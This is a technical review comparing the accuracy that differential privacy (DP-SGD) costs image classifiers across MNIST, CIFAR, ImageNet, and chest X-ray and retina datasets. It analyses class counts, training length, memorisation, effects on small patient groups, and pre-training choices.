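| MNIST | 98.60% | 96.44% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 64 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.77% | 84.06% | 5.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.45% | 55.20% | 13.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The count of extra mistakes and the ratio of errors rank the datasets in opposite orders. Out of 10,000 test images, the stricter budget causes 216 extra mistakes on MNIST and 1,325 on CIFAR-10, so privacy does more harm on CIFAR-10 for anyone who has to deal with the mistakes. MNIST's errors grow more relative to where they started. The ratio is not evidence that CIFAR-10 is less sensitive to noise, because multiplying CIFAR-10's errors by 2.5 would leave the network with about 21% accuracy, not far above guessing.

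Neither measure captures all the accuracy lost to privacy here, because the network at ε = 8 has already lost some. Against the usual non-private baselines of 99.0% to 99.3% for MNIST, the error ratio would be 1.4 to 2.0 at ε = 8 and 3.6 to 5.1 at ε = 1. Zhang's comparison has no such baseline for CIFAR-10, but *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) reports one for a network with similar private accuracy. That network reached 84.05% without privacy and 64% with DP-SGD at ε = 8, a gap of 20 points and an error ratio of 2.3.

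If 84% is also a fair baseline for Zhang's CIFAR-10 network, its error ratio is 2.0 at ε = 8 and 2.8 at ε = 1, and MNIST has the higher ratio at ε = 1. When the baseline was a Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 had the higher ratio at ε = 3, over 3.3 compared with 1.9 for MNIST. Which dataset has the higher error ratio therefore depends on the privacy budget and the baseline, but the accuracy gap in percentage points is much larger on CIFAR-10 in every comparison.

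### From 10 classes to 100

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, but it divides them among 100 classes, so each class has 500 images instead of 5,000. Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Square Roots*, trained the same type of small convolutional network on both datasets from scratch, with δ = 10⁻⁵. These are their results for plain DP-SGD:

| ε | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
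|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 58.0% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 61.9% | 22.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 24.7% |

When ε falls from 8 to 0.5, the network keeps about three quarters of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 and about half on CIFAR-100. Accuracy drops by fewer points on CIFAR-100 (12.7, compared with 15.2 on CIFAR-10) and errors grow by a smaller factor (1.2, compared with 1.4), but only because the network has so little accuracy to lose on CIFAR-100.

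Most of the accuracy loss from privacy protection on CIFAR-100 has probably already occurred at ε = 8. The private network that Kalinin and colleagues trained is 40 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, while the gap for the unprotected 32-layer network that Chielle and colleagues trained is 19 points. The comparison is rough because Kalinin and colleagues give no non-private baseline and the two architectures differ.

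Pre-trained networks allow a cleaner test because *DP-MicroAdam* reports a non-private baseline for each of them on both datasets. The private networks use ε = 8.

| Network | Gap on CIFAR-10 (points) | Gap on CIFAR-100 (points) | Error ratio on CIFAR-10 | Error ratio on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 4.7 | 13.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.0 | 9.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| DeiT-Base | 1.4 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

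Ten times as many classes make the gap three to five times wider, while the error ratio falls slightly. De and colleagues found a similar pattern with a Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet. When they tightened ε from 8 to 1, accuracy dropped from 96.7% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.8% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. The error rate rose by a factor of 1.6 on both datasets. Some of the drop on CIFAR-100 was avoidable, since De and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues reached 83.0% at ε = 1 with a larger pre-trained network.

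### ImageNet from scratch

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ without outside data. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses 55.8% of the time. The previous best result they cite is 6.9%, at a looser ε of 13.2.

Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, raised the accuracy at ε = 8 to 39.2% with the same architecture. They had noticed that when the noise multiplier σ is above 2, ε depends almost entirely on a single quantity $r$, which compares the total signal from one image with the total noise:

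$$r^2 = \frac{q^2T}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon \approx r^2 + 2r\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that an image enters a given batch and $T$ is the number of steps. When Sander and colleagues doubled their batches to 32,768 images and cut training from 72,000 steps to 18,000, ε stayed at about 8 and accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.2%.

Sander and colleagues had reached the 36.1% by improving the training settings. To find these settings, they ran trials with batches of 128 images and reduced σ in proportion, which leaves the noise in the average gradient unchanged and takes 128 times less computation per trial. But σ is then about 0.02, so the trials have no meaningful privacy protection, and the reported ε doesn't include them. They acknowledge that nobody could search this way on data that may only be used for training with privacy protection.

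Newer methods have not beaten 39.2%, though DP-MicroAdam came close with 38.1% in 2025. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) introduces DP-Muon, which evens out the strength of each update across directions. DP-Muon reached 27.3%, compared with 24.6% for DP-SGD. The comparison is fair because both used the same protocol, but both results are below De and colleagues' 32.4%.

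*Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021) reports about 70% accuracy without privacy protection for the 50-layer architecture that De and colleagues and Sander and colleagues used. Sander and colleagues' private network reached only 39%, even though it trained for about 460 epochs and the non-private network trained for 15. Training the non-private network for longer would probably have widened the gap. A 288-layer non-private version reached 79.5%.

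The next table puts results from scratch at ε = 8 side by side.

| Dataset and private network | Private accuracy | Non-private baseline | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Zhang's plain DP-SGD | 98.6% | 99.0–99.3% | 0.4–0.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, De and colleagues, 40 layers | 81.4% | over 95% | over 13.6 | over 3.7 |
| ImageNet, De and colleagues | 32.4% | 69.9% | 37.5 | 2.2 |
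| ImageNet, Sander and colleagues | 39.2% | 69.9% | 30.7 | 2.0 |

The accuracy gap widens from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The error ratio also rises from MNIST to CIFAR-10, but it falls on ImageNet. The baseline there misclassifies 30% of the images, so even random guessing would only multiply its errors by 3.3.

### A weaker signal for each class

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise however many classes there are, but with more classes, fewer images in a batch show any particular one. Suppose a batch of $B$ images is spread evenly over $K$ classes. The images of one class can then contribute at most $C/K$ to the average gradient, where $C$ is the clipping bound. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of $\sigma C/B$. Relative to the largest possible signal from one class, the noise is therefore

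$$\frac{\sigma K}{B}.$$

This comes to 0.007 in one of Sander and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, with σ = 3 and batches of 4,096, and to 0.076 in their best ImageNet run. ImageNet's size allows much larger batches, so the average gradient contains about a tenth as much noise as on CIFAR-10. But each class's share of the signal is a hundredth as large, so the noise is ten times as large relative to that signal.

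This calculation exaggerates the problem because classes share features. A photograph of a wolf also helps a network recognise dogs. Still, the calculation fits the large accuracy losses on CIFAR-100, which has the same total number of images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes.

Having fewer training images per class also lowers accuracy, even when the noise stays the same. When Sander and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 5,000 and kept the noise and the number of steps fixed, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 59.9%. The privacy guarantee also weakened, with ε rising from 7 to 150, so matching the original guarantee would have required far more noise and lowered accuracy further.

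Class size can't explain the differences between Zhang's three datasets, though. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have about 6,000 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, yet accuracy drops six times as much on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

### More steps, more noise

A better explanation for those three datasets is that photographs take longer to learn than digits. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues' unprotected networks needed about 100 epochs on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. At a fixed ε, training for five times as many steps requires about 2.2 times as much noise in each step.

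Sander and colleagues studied the trade-off between longer training and less noise on ImageNet. They used small batches to simulate training runs of different lengths, adjusting the batch size so that the corresponding full-size runs would have roughly the same ε. Compared with 72,000 steps, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with 9,000 steps, 1.3 points higher with 18,000 and 1.9 points lower with 288,000. On CIFAR-10, De and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 2,500 steps. The batch sizes differ, but ImageNet seems to need several times as many steps as CIFAR-10, even though adding steps makes every step noisier.

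The DP-Muon experiments give further support. They included a DP-SGD network with the same architecture and batch size as Sander and colleagues' best one, but with shorter training of 120 epochs, or about 4,700 steps. It was almost 15 points less accurate. Other settings also differed, so the shorter training may not account for the whole difference.

### Do larger networks make it worse?

Harder tasks usually call for larger networks, and DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. One of Zhang's experiments with frozen parameters suggests that the number of noisy parameters is not the main reason the cost grows. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy was 72.7% when 20% of the parameters remained active after the warm-up and 72.6% when 80% did, although the norm of the noise vector is twice as large with 80% active.

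The number of noisy parameters may not explain why freezing helps. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.4% when a random fifth of the parameters were frozen, although this reduces the length of the noise vector by only about 10%, so some other part of the two-phase training may have helped. These results come from single training runs, but the gap of about 4 points is much larger than the variation Zhang reports between runs.

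De and colleagues found that the best depth for a private network increases with ε, so a larger network can be less accurate when the noise is strong. At looser privacy budgets, the benefits of a larger network can outweigh the extra noise. On ImageNet, DP-MicroAdam reached 38.1% accuracy with a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, only about a point less than Sander and colleagues' 50-layer network. The larger DeiT networks lost less accuracy than the smaller ones on both CIFAR datasets.

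### Rare examples

Some of the loss may be unavoidable under a strict privacy budget. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argues that a model often has to memorise individual training examples to reach nearly the best possible accuracy. An algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model predicts that label, but would be unlikely to do so if the example were missing from the training set.

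The argument concerns datasets with a "long tail", meaning many types of image that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 1,000 training images. Common types make up 90% of all images, and any reasonable network classifies them correctly. The other 10% come from 100 rare types, each accounting for one image in a thousand. A network can learn which class a rare type belongs to only from images of that type, so a network that hasn't learned the type guesses and is right 10% of the time.

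By chance, some of the rare types never appear in the training set, and others appear once or more:

| Training images of the type | Share of rare types | Accuracy if the network memorises single examples | Accuracy if it needs at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 37% | 100% | 10% |
| Two or more | 26% | 100% | 100% |

The memorising network gets 67% of the rare test images right and the other network gets 34%. Over all test images, their accuracies are 96.7% and 93.4%. Not learning from single examples therefore lowers accuracy by 3.3 points and doubles the number of errors.

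Differential privacy limits this kind of learning. If there are 10 classes, a network without its one training image of a rare type might guess that type's class correctly 10% of the time. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, adding the image can raise this to at most 27%. With 1,000 classes, a guess is right 0.1% of the time and the limit is 0.27%. At ε = 8, the definition allows almost complete memorisation in both cases, so the accuracy losses measured at that budget must come from how DP-SGD works rather than from the definition.

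In the same example, the accuracy loss can also grow in percentage points while the error ratio stays constant. If there were 400 rare types, making up 40% of the images, the network that needs two examples would lose 13.2 points instead of 3.3, but it would still make twice as many errors as the memorising network. De and colleagues' pre-trained networks showed much the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though it could have other explanations.

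It is less certain how much of the loss on real benchmarks comes from rare examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes proofs that models must memorise types with only one training example to reach nearly optimal accuracy, but says the results may not carry over to more typical datasets. Memorising can also lower accuracy if many labels are wrong. According to *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), networks tend to memorise both useful rare examples and mislabelled ones, and only some memorised examples improve any prediction on the test set.

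However, the invented case may understate the benefit of memorisation, because it assumes that a memorised image helps only with images of the same type. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Which classes lose most

If private networks learn poorly from rare examples, the classes with the fewest images should lose the most accuracy. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) tested this on MNIST by keeping only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8. With ordinary training, the network classified 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶, accuracy fell to 77% on the eights but only to 98% on the twos.

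An average over all digits would hide most of the 20-point loss on 8s. If every other digit lost one point, overall accuracy would drop by only about 3 points.

Clipping and noise did much more damage together than separately. With either one alone, accuracy on the eights was 93%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trace this to the gradients. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three eights, and the network gets them wrong more often, so their gradients are long. These long gradients can overcome the noise if they aren't clipped, and even clipped gradients can gradually adjust the parts of the network that only the eights need if there is no noise. With both clipping and noise, the eights' average gradient was still about 110 in length after 60 epochs, ten times that of the common digits, and clipping cut each image's gradient to at most 1.

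After clipping, three images of the digit 8 can add a vector of length at most 3 to the batch's summed gradient, while the 28 or so images of another digit can add one of length up to 28. The noise vector, spread over the network's 431,000 parameters, has a length of about 525. Repeated steps average out some of the noise, but the 8s start with about a tenth of the signal that another digit has. Training for more epochs did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε, and with only 50 images of an 8 in the training data, the network couldn't learn the digit at any ε below 10.

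Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in more realistic tasks. They trained a network to tell men's from women's faces using 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. On a set of 60,000 nature photographs at ε = 4.67, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but did much worse on smaller ones. Reptiles were an exception. Both networks classified them well even though the class was fairly small, perhaps because a class that is easy to recognise needs fewer examples.

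Later work confirms that the effect can be large, but the smallest group doesn't always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which accuracy fell by 68 points on an under-represented class and 7 points on the others. But on Adult and Dutch, two census datasets, the minority group didn't always lose more. The paper concludes that the outcome also depends on the model, the privacy method and how complex each group's data is.

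Researchers can compare such results by computing each group's accuracy gap and taking the difference between groups, a measure that *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) adopts from Esipova and colleagues. In the MNIST experiment, the gap is 20 points for the eights and 1 point for the twos, so the difference is 19 points.

*SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey of privacy and fairness, describes two ways to reduce the disparity. One is PATE, which trains a student network on noisy votes from many teachers. At similar privacy levels, PATE produced smaller disparities than DP-SGD, and the disparity was lowest with a moderate number of teachers. The other is to give each group its own clipping bound, so that clipping shrinks the gradients of a small group with large gradients less. This requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. The noise must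 also scale with the largest bound, so raising the bound for one group can add noise for every group.

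## Do gains on CIFAR-10 carry over to medical images?

Some gains carry over, but not reliably. Two recent methods for limiting the harm from privacy noise improved accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and medical images. Smaller changes to training gave inconsistent results on X-rays and photographs of the retina. Pre-training on ordinary photographs nearly eliminates the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, but on chest X-rays it did so in one study and left a large loss in another.

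Medical researchers mostly report AUC instead of accuracy. It measures how well a network ranks positive cases above negative ones, and guessing gives 50%.

### Retesting the CIFAR-10 techniques

Mokhtari and colleagues tested private training on two medical datasets. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, and the network decides which of five conditions each X-ray shows, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. EyePACS has 35,126 training and 53,576 test photographs of retinas, each graded from 0 to 4 for the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes.

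At ε = 3, they added De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 techniques in the same order, dropping any that didn't help. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network on ScatterNet features, with δ = 10⁻⁶ for CheXpert and 10⁻⁵ for the other two datasets.

| Technique, in the order added | CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | CheXpert (AUC) | EyePACS (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 79.2% | 57.1% |
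| Best type of normalisation | 68.3% | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 1,024 | 66.5% | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| Weight standardisation | 69.0% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Several altered copies of each image | 69.2% | 81.4% | 65.7% |
| Parameter averaging | 68.1% | 82.2% | 66.7% |

Normalisation helped on all three datasets. The other techniques added at most 1.3 points on CheXpert and 0.3 points on EyePACS, which is little more than the variation between runs. Results also varied for classifiers trained on features from CLIP-type models. For one of them, larger batches raised the AUC by 2.8 points on CheXpert and lowered it by 4.5 points on EyePACS.

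Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not transfer to medical images. But after normalisation, the techniques barely helped their network on CIFAR-10 either, adding at most 0.9 points. De and colleagues had gained 13.4 points from the same techniques with a 40-layer Wide-ResNet at ε = 8. The retest changed the network and the privacy budget as well as the images, so it can't show that the medical images are why the techniques did so little.

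The length of training may also have mattered. Mokhtari and colleagues trained for 20 epochs at every batch size. With batches of 4,096, 20 epochs is more than 1,000 steps on CheXpert but only about 240 on CIFAR-10 and 170 on EyePACS. De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did best with about 2,500 steps at ε = 8. When Mokhtari and colleagues trained the ScatterNet model on EyePACS for more epochs, larger batches did help.

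They also tried Tang and colleagues' method of learning features from artificial images, which holds the CIFAR-10 record for training from scratch. At ε = 1, a linear classifier on these features reached an AUC of 76.8% on CheXpert, slightly below the 77.4% of a linear classifier on ScatterNet features. On EyePACS, it reached 61.6%, compared with 59.8% for the linear classifier on ScatterNet features and 63.7% for the convolutional network on ScatterNet features. The full method, which then trains the whole network, might do better on medical images, as it did on CIFAR-10.

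### Small losses from weak baselines

A private medical network can seem to lose very little performance when compared with its own non-private version. The next table gives AUCs from Mokhtari and colleagues for four models, along with the best non-private results they cite.

| Model | Outside data | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 8 | CheXpert, no privacy | EyePACS, ε = 1 | EyePACS, ε = 8 | EyePACS, no privacy |
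|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on ScatterNet | None | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Wide-ResNet from scratch | None | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Wide-ResNet, all layers fine-tuned | ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Small network on ViT-G/14 features | LAION-2B | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 65.5% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
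| Best known non-private model | ImageNet | – | – | 93.7% | – | – | 95.1% |

On CheXpert at ε = 1, private training lowers the ScatterNet model's AUC by 2.5 points and that of the Wide-ResNet trained from scratch by 10.4, but their private AUCs are only 1.3 points apart. The ScatterNet model loses less mainly because its AUC is lower without privacy. The private ScatterNet model is 15.5 points behind the best non-private model, and the private Wide-ResNet is 16.8 points behind.

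The non-private ScatterNet baseline of 80.7% was also too low to serve as an upper limit, since the private model reached 82.2% at ε = 3 with normalisation and the other techniques. The ScatterNet results for CheXpert in this table seem to come from a version without normalisation, because the AUC at ε = 3 is the same as in the first row of the retest.

On EyePACS, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet has the largest loss, 14.3 points at ε = 1, but a clinic should still prefer it because it has the highest private AUC. Much of the loss disappears at a slightly looser budget of ε = 3, where its AUC rises to 79.2%. The 95.1% figure is a less certain target because it comes from a study on detecting the disease and may not measure the same five-grade task.

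### Pre-training on photographs or on X-rays

Large public models perform much worse on medical images than on everyday objects. Without any private data, ViT-G/14 had an AUC of 59.1% on CheXpert and 50.7% on EyePACS, the latter almost the same as random guessing. A private classifier can get most of its CIFAR-10 accuracy from public data, but for these medical tasks it has to learn nearly everything from the patients' images.

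Mokhtari and colleagues compare the 94.7% accuracy that De and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet's AUCs on the medical datasets. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, and the medical tasks are harder even without privacy, so comparing the losses from privacy is better. The CIFAR-10 network can't have lost more than 5.3 points of accuracy, while the medical networks lost 9.2 and 14.3 points of AUC.

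Those losses are not inevitable. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results on chest X-rays, using a network that had learned only from ordinary photographs before it was fine-tuned on X-rays. The network, NFNet-F0, has 72 million parameters and was designed to work without batch normalisation. The second dataset in the table, MIMIC-CXR, has 377,000 chest X-rays.

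| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network, no privacy | Best non-private result they cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 84.0% |

At ε = 8, NFNet-F0 loses only 0.7 points on CheXpert and 1.6 on MIMIC-CXR. It also scores 6.6 points higher on CheXpert than Mokhtari and colleagues' fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, which may be partly due to the choice of public data. NFNet-F0 was pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K. The Wide-ResNet was pretrained on the standard ImageNet, which is about a tenth of that size, with images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, although the X-rays were 224×224.

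Berrada and colleagues list large batches and parameter averaging among the four changes that most improve private training. Both also helped on CIFAR-10, so they may still be useful for X-rays despite their inconsistent results in the retest.

A larger and newer study was less favourable to pretraining on photographs. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets across four countries. It trained a ConvNeXt with 49.5 million parameters from each of five starting points to recognise four conditions and the absence of any finding. The table shows AUCs averaged over the five datasets, with drops calculated from unrounded values.

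| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 63.9% | 52.1% | 11.8 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 84.6% | 66.8% | 17.8 |
| 1.7 billion web images, without labels (DINOv3) | 85.7% | 73.2% | 12.5 |
| Chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR | 87.1% | 82.1% | 5.1 |
| The same X-rays, with private pre-training | 84.4% | 77.2% | 7.3 |

Pretraining on X-rays instead of ImageNet added only 2.6 points without privacy, but 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1. The advantage was largest on the smallest dataset, where the network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 88.5% to 59.4%. That dataset had 12,000 training images, and a single hospital may have no more.

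On CheXpert, the ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet had an AUC of 69.3% at ε ≤ 9, which is 12.5 points below its non-private version. Berrada and colleagues' network lost only 0.7 points. The two studies used different test images and lists of findings, so their AUCs aren't directly comparable, but that doesn't explain the difference between the losses. More public data, a different architecture and better-tuned private training could all have helped Berrada and colleagues. According to the newer study, hospitals rarely have the resources for very large batches and long training.

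The comparison also makes X-ray pre-training look better than it is. The labels in MIMIC-CXR covered the same five findings, so the network could recognise them before it trained on any private images. In seven of the 100 private runs, the model was best after the first epoch, and all seven had started from X-rays. The private runs that started from X-rays also used half the learning rate of the others. The results for random parameters, however, are probably too pessimistic. That network reached only 64.9% on CheXpert without privacy, so it was poorly trained even before noise was added.

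Other hospitals' X-rays are patient data too, so it is hard to treat them as public. The network in the last row of the table was pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR with DP-SGD at ε = 7.9, which gives both sets of patients a privacy guarantee. At ε ≤ 1, it was 4.9 points worse than the network with ordinary X-ray pre-training but 4.0 points better than the one that started from DINOv3.

De and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results by fine-tuning all the layers of a pre-trained network. But on the X-rays in this study, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, beat full fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the network pre-trained on X-rays, LoRA cut the loss at ε ≤ 1 from 3.8 to 1.8 points on one dataset and from 5.5 to 2.5 on another. However, on both medical datasets, Mokhtari and colleagues' Wide-ResNet did better with full fine-tuning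 than when only its last layer was trained. The best choice seems to depend more on the network and its starting point than on whether the images are medical.

### Newer training methods

Some newer methods correlate DP-SGD's noise across steps so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise, without weakening the privacy guarantee. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* introduces one such method, NoiseCurve, which uses unlabelled public images to estimate the curvature of the loss and chooses the correlations based on that estimate.

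NoiseCurve helped on both kinds of images. At ε = 5, it raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 54.6% to 58.1%. On ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays, it raised the AUC of a transformer fine-tuned with LoRA from 58.2% to 62.6%. At ε = 8, it raised the AUC from 59.2% to 64.5%, still at least 9 points below the non-private results of 73.6% and 75.1%. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, every method performed close to chance.

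The choice of network may have contributed to these low scores, because *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) describes private training of transformers as unstable. The pretraining data probably mattered more. On the same dataset, the ConvNeXt pretrained on other chest X-rays reached 73.7% at ε ≤ 1, while the one pretrained on ImageNet reached 59.2%.

Zhang's method of freezing some parameters after a warm-up also helped on medical images. Zhang trained networks from scratch on EyePACS at ε = 8 to detect diabetic retinopathy of any grade. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a network flags, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it does not flag.

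| Training method | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 71.3% | 61% | 65.8% |
| Plain DP-SGD | 61.4% | 4% | 98.6% |
| Random parameters frozen | 66.8% | 46% | 75.6% |
| Parameters with weak gradients frozen | 68.2% | 52% | 74.2% |

The DP-SGD network missed 96% of the diseased eyes, which would make it useless for screening. Its AUC doesn't reflect this, because AUC depends only on how a network ranks the images. A network can rank diseased eyes somewhat higher than healthy ones and still score nearly all of the diseased eyes below the threshold for flagging disease.

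Plain accuracy would have been even more misleading. If a quarter of the eyes were diseased, the DP-SGD network would classify 75% of the images correctly and the non-private network only 65%, because the DP-SGD network calls almost every eye healthy and most of them are. This problem doesn't arise on CIFAR-10, because its ten classes are the same size.

Zhang used a fixed threshold, so the result doesn't prove that the DP-SGD network had learned almost nothing about the disease. A lower threshold would have caught more diseased eyes but caused more false alarms. The large chest X-ray study chose its thresholds on separate validation images, and no such collapse occurred, but errors still increased. For the network pretrained on ImageNet, privacy at ε ≤ 1 raised the share of missed findings from 21% to 33% and the share of false alarms from 25% to 41%. For the network pretrained on X-rays,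 missed findings rose only from 19% to 22% and false alarms from 22% to 28%.

Freezing randomly chosen parameters produced 5.4 of the 6.8 points of AUC that Zhang's method gained, so most of the improvement came from freezing itself rather than from how the parameters were chosen. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. However, the non-private EyePACS network was weak, so it is unclear whether the method would help as much with a network good enough for clinical use.

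### Differences between patients

Private training can hurt small groups most, so an average AUC could hide large losses for some patients. Berrada and colleagues compared groups by age, sex and race on MIMIC-CXR at ε = 8. Each group's AUC differed from the overall AUC by about as much with privacy as without it, though the results for small groups varied more.

In the five-dataset study, gaps between age groups were somewhat wider at ε ≤ 1. The average gap between the best and worst age group grew from 3.9 to 4.4 points for the network that started from X-rays, and from 5.0 to 6.2 for the one that started from DINOv3. Patients aged 70 or over usually had the lowest AUC. The network that started from random parameters had the narrowest gap, but only because its predictions were close to guessing for every age group. The AUC of the worst-served group is therefore more informative than the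 gap. It averaged 78.2% for the network that started from X-rays and 61.3% for the one that started from ImageNet.

In both 2026 chest X-ray studies, the privacy guarantee covers each image rather than each patient. Patients with several images therefore get a weaker guarantee, as do writers who contributed many digits to MNIST. CheXpert has about 3.5 images per patient.

To protect whole patients, DP-SGD would have to sample and clip all of a patient's images together. CheXpert would then have 64,540 units to sample, one per patient, instead of 224,316 images. By the accountant's relation, the same number of steps at the same ε would need about 3.5 times as much noise in each average gradient, so protecting each patient would probably lower AUC more than results with a per-image guarantee suggest.
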